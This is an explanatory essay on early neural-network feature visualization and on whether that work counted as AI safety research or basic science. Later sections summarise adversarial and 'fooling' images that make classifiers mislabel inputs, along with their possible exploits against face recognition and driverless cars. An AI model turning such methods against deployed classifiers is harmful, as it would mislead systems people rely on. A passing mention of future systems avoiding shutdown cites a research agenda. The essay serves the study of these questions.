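# Was early feature visualization AI safety research, or basic science justified by safety later?

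## How does feature visualization work?

Feature visualization is a set of techniques for learning what one part of a neural network detects, by making or finding inputs, usually images, that activate that part strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the usual version, which they named activation maximization, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). The general public learned of the idea in June 2015, when a team at Google published the dreamlike pictures now known as DeepDream. Researchers who had worked on the method later presented it as a contribution to AI safety, the effort to prevent unintended harm from AI systems. Whether the early work had that purpose, or was basic science that acquired it later, depends mostly on what people wrote and when, but also on what the method does.

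### Classifiers, layers, channels and neurons

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "gorilla". Most of the relevant classifiers are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a version with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, with three colour values per pixel, so a picture of 227 by 227 pixels becomes 154,587 numbers.

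A neuron is a small calculation that multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and, in most of these networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, one set of weights slides across the picture and gives an activation at every position. The resulting grid is a channel, and a neuron is one position in it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) studied a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions each, or 43,264 neurons. Researchers often say "unit" for either a neuron or a channel.

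Training gradually adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. No one specifies what each channel should detect. Roughly, the first layers respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last ones to whole objects, but researchers have to find the details after training. Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 151 of their fifth layer responded to the faces of humans, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. They attributed this to faces being useful partial information for choosing among the classes that do exist.

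One way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain the drawbacks in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it could be responding to the bird or the branch, and the collection may not include a picture that would settle which. The alternative is to make a picture from scratch.

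### Activation maximization

Write x for the image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. R(x) is a penalty for images that are implausible in some way, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The aim is to find the x that makes

a(x) − λR(x)

as large as possible. The program starts from a blank image or random noise and repeats one step many times:

x ← x + η∇(a(x) − λR(x))

The gradient, ∇, gives the rate at which the quantity in brackets would rise if each pixel value were increased slightly on its own, and η is the step size. Training uses the same calculus to change the weights to fit the pictures, whereas feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

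In a simple example, the image x has two pixels and the neuron computes only a weighted sum, a(x) = w·x, with w = (3, −1). The activation rises with the first pixel's value and falls with the second's. The penalty is the squared length of x, R(x) = ‖x‖², with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1. The gradient of a is w, and the gradient of λR is 2λx, which equals x here, so each step adds a tenth of (w − x) to x. Starting from (0, 0), the first step gives (0.3, −0.1). The second adds a tenth of (2.7, −0.9), which gives (0.57, −0.19).

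| Step | x with penalty | a(x) | x without penalty | a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, −0.1) | 1.0 | (0.3, −0.1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.57, −0.19) | 1.9 | (0.6, −0.2) | 2 |
| 3 | (0.813, −0.271) | 2.71 | (0.9, −0.3) | 3 |
| 10 | (1.95, −0.65) | 6.5 | (3, −1) | 10 |
| 50 | (2.98, −0.99) | 9.9 | (15, −5) | 50 |

With the penalty, the steps get smaller as x approaches (3, −1), where w − x is zero. The best picture for this neuron is therefore the neuron's own weights. Without the penalty, the gradient is always w, and the values grow without limit. Doubling λ would halve the answer to (1.5, −0.5), so in this example the penalty changes only the strength of the picture, not its pattern. Erhan and colleagues likewise observed that, for any first-layer unit, the best input of bounded length is proportional to the unit's weights. They enforced the bound by rescaling the image after each step instead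 of subtracting a penalty.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the toy formula to a real classifier, replacing a(x) with a class score and keeping the squared-length penalty. Starting from an image of zeros, they maximized the raw score rather than the probability the network computes from it, because the probability of "banana" also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

The activation of a neuron deep in a network is a nonlinear function of the pixels, so the direction of the gradient changes as the picture changes, and there may be many local maxima. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points per unit in their small networks and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. In larger classifiers, this agreement can be misleading, because a unit may respond to several quite different things and different starting points often lead to the same one.

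### Noise, and three ways to suppress it

The procedure easily raises the activation when run on a large classifier without constraints, but the resulting picture is useless. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that a person sees only as fine-grained static.

Part of the explanation is that very few settings of the 154,587 numbers in an image look like a photograph, and nothing in a(x) favors those that do. A network also behaves almost linearly over short distances, so thousands of tiny, individually meaningless pixel changes can add up to a large activation. Yosinski and colleagues took this explanation from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel them.

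*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) attributes the fine grain of the noise to how the networks are built. Many networks move a filter across the picture in strides of two or more positions. If the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride, its placements overlap unevenly. With a width of three and a stride of two, the filter covers some pixels twice as often as their neighbours along each axis, and therefore four times as often in two dimensions. This uneven overlap produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The paper attributes the less regular part of the noise to max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations.

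Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested a different explanation. In the first layer, filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, while filters for fine edges averaged only 5.4. To use both, the second layer may need larger weights on the fine-edge filters. Those weights also multiply the gradient as it passes back to the pixels, which would amplify fine detail. Two years later, in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online machine-learning journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) wrote that nobody yet fully understood the patterns, though they thought strides and pooling were an important part of the cause.

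The remedies are better understood than the disease. Olah and colleagues sort them into three families.

The most direct method is to penalize high frequencies, which are abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. R(x) can measure the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the program can blur the picture slightly during optimization. But genuine edges are also abrupt changes, so blurring weakens them along with the noise.

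Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly and at random before each step. A checkerboard pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid is strengthened on one step and weakened on the next, while a dog's ear is still recognizable after moving three pixels. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations were very effective.

The strongest constraint is a learned prior. Researchers train a second network on real photographs and restrict the search to pictures that this network can produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, so the search adjusts this code instead of individual pixels. The results look far more like photographs, but it becomes hard to tell whether a detail comes from the classifier under study or from the generator.

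The 2017 method of Olah and colleagues relied on random transformations and a change of coordinates. Rather than pixels, their program adjusted the image's Fourier components, the waves of different fineness and direction that add up to an image, and scaled them so that all had equal energy. Coarse waves dominate in natural photographs, so after this scaling a step of a given size changes coarse structure much more than fine grain. They also decorrelated the colour values, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs, using correlations measured in the training set. This change of coordinates doesn't affect which images score highest, but it does affect the path the optimization takes, and so possibly which local maximum it reaches.

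The program took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each number separately, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to five degrees either way, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Olah and colleagues thought the pictures were much better than earlier ones, but admitted that a fair comparison was hard to make. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) work with frequencies in a similar way.

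### The DeepDream objective

Activation maximization, as described so far, needs someone to choose a unit in advance. DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, first presented under the name in their title, needs only a choice of layer, and it usually starts from a photograph. The quantity to maximize is the sum of the squared activations of all units in the layer:

L(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)²

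By the chain rule its gradient is

∇L(x) = Σ 2aᵢ(x)∇aᵢ(x)

Squaring the activations therefore multiplies each unit's gradient in the total by twice that unit's current activation, which makes the procedure amplify what the layer already detects. If one unit has an activation of 2 and another has 0.5, the multipliers are 4 and 1, so the step pushes the first unit four times as hard as the second. A unit at zero gets no push. If the objective were the plain sum of activations, the units would count equally whatever the photograph contained.

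The effect compounds because a stronger activation brings a larger multiplier at the next step. If a cloud looks faintly like a bird, each step makes it more birdlike and the bird-detecting units respond more strongly, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues phrased the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!"

In Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a single line sets the objective by copying the layer's activations into the place where the program stores the layer's gradient. This is the rule above without the factor of 2, which makes no difference because the program rescales each step to a standard size. The default settings shift the image at random by up to 32 pixels at each step and work through four sizes of the picture, each 1.4 times the last, with ten steps at each. Without the random shift, Odena and colleagues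 got severe checkerboard artifacts. *DeepDream* (2015), by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, explained that users of the released code could choose the layer, the number of iterations and the zoom. Low layers produce brushstrokes and ornament, while high layers produce animals and buildings, depending on what photographs the network was trained on.

### What a researcher can learn from the pictures

Feature visualization shows what a unit responds to, and synthesized images sometimes reveal more of this than photographs do. For one channel in the network of Yosinski and colleagues, the nine most activating photographs all showed dog faces. The synthesized images also contained hints of flowers, and the channel responded to the flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam. Synthesized images are also evidence about what causes a neuron to activate. Another Distill article, on *curve detectors*, argues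 that if maximizing a neuron's activation produces a curve, then the neuron detects curves rather than something that tends to accompany them.

Some neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and they take such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

Occasionally the picture shows that a network has learned the wrong thing. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch,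 the network's caption still mentioned one.

Their other example is a bug that swaps the colour channels of every picture before the classifier receives it. Accuracy scores might never reveal the bug, because the classifier trains and runs on the same swapped colours. When Nguyen and colleagues deliberately trained a network on swapped images, the pictures they synthesized from it had the swapped colours too.

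## What would make it safety research rather than basic science?

A researcher can learn something about a network from a picture that exposes swapped colour channels, and an engineer can use the same picture to find a fault to repair. Whether the work that produced it was basic science or safety research depends on how those terms are defined and whether the same work can be both.

### Basic research, with and without a use in view

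The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which statisticians use to measure research spending, defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn what underlies observable facts, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research seeks new knowledge mainly for a specific practical aim. These definitions depend on the researcher's purpose, so two people could run the same experiment and only one of them would be doing basic research. Finding an application later would not change how the work is classified.

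The OECD also divides basic research into pure basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake, and oriented basic research, which seeks broad knowledge that the researcher expects will help solve a recognised or foreseeable problem. The manual's example of oriented research is work aimed generally at saving energy, with no specific use in view. By this definition, someone who studied neural networks because understanding them would probably help make them safe one day was doing basic research with a safety motive.

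*Pasteur's Quadrant* (Stokes, 1997) treats the pursuit of understanding and the pursuit of practical use as entirely separate matters. Stokes was arguing against an idea he traced to Vannevar Bush, who led American war research in the 1940s. Bush wrote in 1945 that scientists perform basic research without thought of practical ends. Readers came to picture basic and applied research as opposite ends of a line, so that every step towards use was a step away from understanding.

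Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, an essay on the same scheme, asks where Louis Pasteur belongs on that line. Pasteur wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level, and he wanted to do so in order to deal with anthrax in sheep, cholera in chickens and spoilage in milk and wine. Placing him in the middle would suggest that he cared moderately about each aim. He cared fully about both, so he belongs at both ends, which is impossible for a single point on a line. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two questions:

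| | No use inspired the work | A use inspired the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Sought fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Did not** | Stokes gave this no name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he looked for a model of the atom. Edison wanted commercial lighting and, according to Stokes, never gave five minutes to the deeper significance of what he found. He once noticed an odd effect in a heated filament, wrote it in his notebook and moved on, although it might have led him to the electron. Stokes added that researchers can care to any degree about understanding and about use.

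Feature visualization was clearly meant to produce understanding, so the open question is what use, if any, it was meant for. A researcher who wanted pictures of neurons in order to build more accurate classifiers would be doing use-inspired research, as Pasteur did, but not safety research. Stokes also meant research "directly influenced in its course" by both aims, which takes more than a hope that the work will prove useful. If a researcher would have run exactly the same experiments without ever thinking of safety, the work fits the OECD's category of oriented basic research better than Stokes's use-inspired category.

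Alternatively, researchers may have done the work for its own sake, and someone found a safety use for it later. *Pasteur's Quadrant* has no label for that sequence. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a conference abstract, proposes "Fermi's quadrant" for cases where existing knowledge, such as nuclear physics, becomes the starting point for a new use, such as the atom bomb. It warns that people often confuse this with Pasteur's case. The label applies to the later application, though, and doesn't change how the original physics is classified.

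Calling a project basic research does not mean it is less valuable. Stokes wanted science policy to pay more attention to work like Pasteur's, but *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* stresses that he did not rank it above Bohr's or Edison's.

### Four senses of "safety research"

Both schemes classify research by what the researcher wanted. *RIP*, an essay on American science policy in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this a serious weakness because it leaves out what happens to the results afterwards. It proposes dropping the words "basic" and "applied" and speaking instead of discovery and invention over several decades. The team that discovered the transistor effect, for instance, had to invent a working transistor to demonstrate it, and later discoveries and inventions built on both.

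The objection is fair, but dropping the question of motive would go too far here, since part of the dispute is about what people intended. It is simpler to keep motive and to ask about the rest separately. "Safety research" can then mean any of four things:

- **Motive:** the authors did the work at least partly to reduce harm from AI.
- **Framing:** the authors wrote that the work would help to reduce harm.
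- **Design:** the authors built the method and its tests for a safety task. They might, for example, plant a fault in a model and measure whether people who see the pictures can find it.
- **Effect:** the work reduced some risk.

Suppose a doctoral student writes a program that draws what each unit in a chest X-ray classifier responds to, because she wonders whether two networks trained on the same X-rays learn the same features. Her grant comes from a patient safety fund, so she promises safer diagnosis in the first paragraph of her paper. Her experiments measure how sharp the pictures are and how well the two networks' units match. Two years later, a hospital engineer runs her program on a new classifier and finds that it relies on a metal marker that one clinic tapes to its patients. The hospital drops the classifier before it misdiagnoses anyone.

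The student's project fails the test of motive, because she was curious about networks and would have done the same work without the hospital. It passes on framing because of one paragraph. It fails on design, because none of her experiments tested whether the pictures help anyone find a fault, but it passes on effect. A historian would call the project safety research after reading only her introduction, or basic science after reading only her experiments.

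Definitions of AI safety tend not to distinguish some of these senses. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to the field if and only if "it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI systems. "Aimed" could refer to the student's reasons or to her experiments. They also discuss a rival view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and that a project belongs to it by using that discipline's methods, such as the systematic identification of hazards. This view is close to the design sense, and it can include a project whatever the researchers wanted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one project to belong to several fields, so in their scheme, as in Stokes's, work can be both basic science and safety research.

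### What "AI safety" covered around 2015

The answer also depends on which harms count. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out an agenda that shows what people concerned with the subject were discussing in the year of DeepDream. It was the basis for an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures. The short-term part covers jobs and inequality, legal and ethical questions such as liability for self-driving cars, and computer science for robust systems. Russell and colleagues divided that last topic into four problems:

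- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system that meets them does not still behave in unwanted ways. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might dump its dirt and collect it again.
- **Security:** preventing deliberate manipulation.
- **Control:** keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

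The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, including systems that have reason to avoid being switched off.

The agenda has no heading for interpretability. The nearest item, under long-term validity, is a proposal to study how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations. Russell and colleagues thought little work existed on this. Feature visualization could have fit there, because a network whose learned concept of a dumbbell includes an arm is a modest example of the problem. Its absence is only mild evidence that safety researchers did not yet see it as part of their field, since Russell and colleagues said their list was not exhaustive.

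Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a broad meaning of AI safety, which covers any harm from AI systems, from a narrow one, concerned only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They say the narrow meaning is as old as the phrase, but they support this with a single statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, which does not show how most people used the phrase in 2015. The broad meaning was in print by 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote about accidents caused by the poor design of real-world systems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced that paper for Google, Olah described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

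Checking a classifier for mistakes can count as safety research under the broad meaning, but only if the mistakes could harm someone. If a hospital's classifier relies on a metal marker, patients may be hurt, and finding the fault prevents that. Stopping a network from confusing two breeds of terrier improves its accuracy but doesn't make anyone safer.

The same check does not count as safety research in the narrow sense. An image classifier returns a list of scores. It doesn't pursue goals or resist correction, and repairing it does nothing about a future system that might. The work would qualify only with a further argument, for instance that methods for looking inside a classifier will later work on far more capable systems, where a hidden fault could be disastrous. An early paper that mentions debugging may show a safety purpose in the broad sense, but it would show one in the narrow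 sense only if it also made an argument like this.

### How to judge evidence of motive

Motive is the hardest of the four to establish because, unlike framing and design, it can't be read directly from the papers. The best evidence is an author's explanation written at the time, since nobody in 2013 could know which motives would be worth claiming in 2023. A private letter or personal essay is better evidence than a grant application, because applicants have a financial incentive to say what the funder wants to hear.

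The next kind of evidence is what researchers did at the time, including which experiments they chose, whom they worked with and which jobs they took. These choices often take more commitment than writing a sentence in an introduction, but they usually have several possible explanations. A researcher may join a safety team out of concern about AI, or because the team has interesting problems and good computers.

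Later recollection is the weakest of the three, though it may be the only evidence of what someone privately thought. People remember the past in light of what happened later, and once a field is respected, they have some reason to place themselves at its beginning. A recollection deserves more trust when a document from the time supports it, or when it doesn't make the speaker look good.

Even texts from the time need care, because scientists describe the same work differently to different people. In *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice*, Calvert (2004) found six definitions of "basic research" in interviews with British and American scientists and policy-makers. Her 2006 paper drew on interviews with 49 researchers and policy-makers. *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (Science|Business, 2006) reports her finding that scientists can present their work as more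 applied when that suits them, and can call it basic to protect it from demands for results. One scientist used the word "basic" early in any conversation with a company to make clear that the grant was unlikely to produce anything patentable. Officials likewise moved nuclear fusion from "applied" to "basic", partly because applied programmes have to show practical progress sooner.

Calvert studied the word "basic", and her interviews were not about AI. But if scientists choose that word to suit the listener, they may choose "safety" in the same way. A sentence about safety in a paper therefore shows how the work was presented, but only suggests why it was done.

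By the same reasoning, a paper's not mentioning safety is weak evidence that safety wasn't a motive. Papers seldom record private motives, and in the mid-2010s a researcher who worried about powerful future systems may have had reason not to say so. After watching the four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, remarked on how often researchers had insisted that the talks deal only with short-term issues. This is one observer's impression from a year after DeepDream, but it suggests that some audiences did not welcome discussion of longer-term risks.

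How much silence counts depends on how likely the author was to speak. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a motive after silence = odds before × P(silence | motive) / P(silence | no motive)

Suppose an author is equally likely to have had a safety motive or not. The percentages below for who mentions safety are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Where the author is writing | Authors with the motive who mention safety | Authors without it who mention safety | Chance of the motive after a mention | Chance of the motive after silence |
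|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical conference | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Application to a safety fund | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

In a conference paper, leaving out safety barely changes the estimate, from 50% to 45%, while mentioning it is strong evidence because the author had little to gain from doing so. In the application, an omission is stronger evidence and a mention is weaker. Ten conference papers by the same author that don't mention safety would lower the estimate to about 12% if each were independent evidence. They usually aren't, because a single habit of leaving safety out of technical papers could explain all ten.

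## What reasons did the first papers and essays give, 2009 to 2016?

Apart from DeepDream, early feature visualization came mostly from university groups in Montreal, New York, Oxford, Cornell and Wyoming. In the introductions and conclusions of their papers, nearly all of these groups said they wanted to understand neural networks, and several added that understanding would lead to better ones. The paper closest to a safety concern is about images that fool classifiers, and its authors had not set out to make them.

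### Understanding, and a comparison with the brain

Until 2006, no one knew an efficient way to train densely connected networks with many layers. By June 2009, when Erhan and colleagues wrote their report, researchers could compare such networks by their error rates and display the first layer's weights as pictures, but they had few ways to see what the higher layers had learned. Erhan and colleagues saw a need for "qualitative comparisons of the solutions learned by various deep architectures".

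They trained two kinds of network: a deep belief network, which can generate images, and a stacked denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore corrupted ones. They used 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits and 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels, as training data. They compared activation maximization with two other techniques on the deep belief network. The first held a single unit on and let the network generate images to match. The second added up the patterns that the previous layer detects, weighted by their connections to the unit. Activation maximization gave sharper patterns than the weighted sums.

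The pictures also changed their opinion of the deep belief network. Its first-layer weights looked so unpromising on photographs that they might have dismissed it as a bad model, but the pictures showed that its second and third layers had learned something quite interesting. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the optimization no longer converged on a single picture for each unit.

Erhan and colleagues hoped that visualization techniques would help researchers understand "how and why deep architectures work". They likened their approach to how neuroscientists study individual neurons, and they planned to compare a network's higher units with the features the visual cortex presumably encodes.

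By late 2013, convolutional networks had become the usual choice for recognizing images, and Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for asking what these networks capture. Besides pictures of whole classes, they introduced the saliency map, which marks the pixels in a photograph that most affect a class score. For each pixel, the program computes how fast the score would change with each of the three colour values and keeps the largest rate, ignoring the sign. If the rates for one pixel are 0.8, −1.1 and 0.2, its saliency is 1.1.

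The practical use Simonyan and colleagues demonstrated for their saliency maps was locating objects without training on hand-drawn boxes, since salient pixels tend to lie on the object. Their error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest was 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for their own entry a year earlier and 29.9% for the winner.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, complained that the design of image representations was "still driven empirically" and that nobody understood their properties well. They asked how much of a photograph survives in each layer. Given the activations Φ₀ that a photograph produces, their program looks for an image x that makes

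‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

as small as possible, where Φ(x) stands for the activations that x produces. The procedure is close to activation maximization, except that it aims to match a whole set of activations instead of raising one.

Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered nearly the original photograph from the early layers. From the deepest layers, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes, so those layers had lost much of the information about where things were. When they weakened the penalty R, the program found images that matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled anything natural. They noted this in passing, as a fact about the networks.

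Olah stated a similar interest in *Visualizing Representations*, a blog essay he published in January 2015, five months before DeepDream. The essay discusses ways to display high-dimensional data, such as the long lists of numbers that a network's layers produce. He found this problem very interesting in itself, but his "real goal" was "to understand the internal operations of deep neural networks". The DeepDream post by Mordvintsev and colleagues also began from a lack of that understanding.

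A personal essay like this is good evidence of what interested Olah at the time, but his sentence doesn't show whether he was only curious or wanted the understanding for some further purpose, such as making networks safe.

### Better models and debugging

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) gave a scientific reason and a practical one. They called the lack of insight into these networks "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, and wrote that without that insight, researchers could develop better models only by trial and error.

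Their method starts from a real photograph. They run it through the network, choose one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero, then work back towards the pixels one layer at a time. Where the network kept only the largest of several neighbouring activations, they return that value to its original position, which they recorded during the first run. They set negative values to zero and apply the network's filters, flipped. The result resembles a piece of the photograph, reduced to the structures that caused the activation. Simonyan and colleagues soon showed that this is the same as computing a gradient, except in how the two methods treat negative values.

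The reconstructions could show that a natural guess about what a channel detected was wrong. The photographs that most activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but their reconstructions all showed the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also used visualization to examine AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its first layer had filters for very coarse and very fine patterns but few for anything in between. The second layer contained artifacts because the first layer's filters moved across the picture four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus narrowed those filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.2% to 16.5% on the validation images. Visualization clearly led to a repair here, though the improvement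 was in benchmark accuracy.

Another of Zeiler and Fergus's experiments looks more like auditing. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a pomeranian's face but left a ball visible, the top label changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". They wanted to learn whether the classifier located the object or used its surroundings. A safety engineer might run the same test to find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong part of a picture, but Zeiler and Fergus didn't discuss the harm a mistake might cause.

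Their improvement gave later researchers a practical argument for visualization. Yosinski and colleagues cited it in 2015 when they wrote that understanding what a network has learned is "interesting in its own right" and also "one key way of further improving models". They were also thinking of newcomers, who could download ready-made software and apply it in new fields without knowing why their models worked or failed. For newcomers and experts alike, they released a program that displays every channel's activations live while the user moves objects in front of a webcam.

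The program revealed a weakness that could have prompted a remark about reliability. Yosinski and colleagues expected the probabilities to be low and steady when the camera showed none of the thousand ImageNet classes, but camera noise alone often changed them considerably. They reported this as a surprising observation about the last three layers and contrasted it with the steadier behaviour of lower layers.

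*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in CNNs* (2016) presents a free collection of visualization programs to help improve network architectures, find better models and understand their performance. The later survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists two other papers from 2016. One, from a workshop on visualization for deep learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is about separating the several kinds of feature that one neuron detects. The other is about synthesizing a neuron's preferred inputs with a generator network.

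### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted the value of studying single units. They collected the pictures that most activated a unit, as earlier researchers had done, and then the pictures that most activated a random mixture of all the units in the layer. Both sets seemed equally coherent. They concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning, and that inspecting units had so far had "relatively little utility" beyond confirming certain intuitions. This judgment covered earlier work by two of the co-authors, Erhan and Fergus.

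The second half of the paper introduced adversarial examples. Given a picture and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the picture that would make the classifier give it that label. For every picture they tried, they found a change too small to see. In one series, AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich", although the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Networks with different layers or training data also mislabelled many of the altered pictures.

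Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a puzzle about generalization, because a network that does well on new pictures fails on others that people can't tell apart from them. The paper doesn't discuss an attacker, despite the word "adversarial." They proposed using the examples to improve training. On handwritten digits, a small network trained on a changing pool of adversarial examples had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary weight decay and about 1.3% for dropout, another method of preventing overfitting.

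### Images that fool classifiers

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported the reverse failure. They produced pictures that were unrecognizable to people, yet classifiers labeled them with near certainty.

Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. It picks one of these, alters it at random and runs it through the classifier. The altered image replaces the current best in any class where it scores higher, so a variant of the best lizard image can become the best starfish image.

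They stored images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value mutates on its own, producing something like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network calculates each pixel's colour from its position. If the network passes the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve, for example, the left half mirrors the right. This encoding produces regular patterns. People had already used it to evolve recognizable pictures on Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose which images survive.

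Nguyen and colleagues tested AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, a smaller network trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

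Although the median confidence for static on AlexNet was low, images for 45 of the 1,000 classes still reached at least 99%. The regular patterns did far better in a quarter of the time. Many contained a distinguishing feature of their class. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white.

The confidence figures are easier to understand from how a classifier computes them. It turns the raw scores S into probabilities that must add up to one:

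P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k))

A high probability therefore means that class c scores well above the other classes on the list, not that the picture looks like c. The list has no entry for "none of these". If 999 classes score 0, a score of about 16 gives the remaining class a probability of 99.99%. Nguyen and colleagues gave a related explanation, which was that the classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part of it that contains real photographs. They thought a model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur at all might be harder to fool, but such models did not yet work well on pictures as large as ImageNet's.

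They then tried to make the networks harder to fool. Adding the fooling images to LeNet's training data as an extra class didn't help, even after 15 rounds of retraining and evolving new images. With AlexNet, it cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. They also averaged the scores of three networks with different designs, but evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

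The discussion in the 2015 revision of the paper ends with possible consequences. Someone might get past a security camera that recognizes faces or voices by presenting a pattern that bystanders would take for noise. A hidden background pattern might mislead an image search engine about the subject of a web page. Nguyen and colleagues saw "the possibility of costly exploits" because industries, including "safety-critical ones such as driverless cars", were adopting these networks. The conclusion repeats the phrase about costly exploits.

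This is a safety concern in the broad sense, since Russell and colleagues listed security against deliberate manipulation among their four research problems in the same year. The paper therefore counts as safety research by its framing, although that framing takes up one paragraph and a clause. The abstract covers only the differences between human and computer vision and how far the networks generalize.

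Nguyen and colleagues wrote that they "did not set out to produce unrecognizable images". They had hoped for recognizable ones. They entered some of the results in a competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them, and they wrote a companion paper on using networks and evolution for automated creativity. This suggests that the project began as research on evolution and creativity, and that they recognized the security problem once they had the results.

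The experiments fit both security research and basic science. Retraining and averaging were attempts to prevent the failure, as a security researcher would try to do. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether images evolved to fool one network would fool another, and found that AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. That figure would matter to an attacker without access to the target network, but Nguyen and colleagues presented the test as a way to find out whether different networks learn the same features.

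Nguyen and colleagues described their evolutionary program as a new way to visualize features, and wrote that such tools help researchers see what networks have learned and whether the features transfer to other tasks. They did not offer visualization as a protection against the danger they described, which came from the same kind of procedure. Besides evolving fooling images, they made some by gradient ascent, using the method of Simonyan and colleagues with small changes. They maximized the probability, aiming for 99.99%, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had maximized the raw score to get a recognizable picture.

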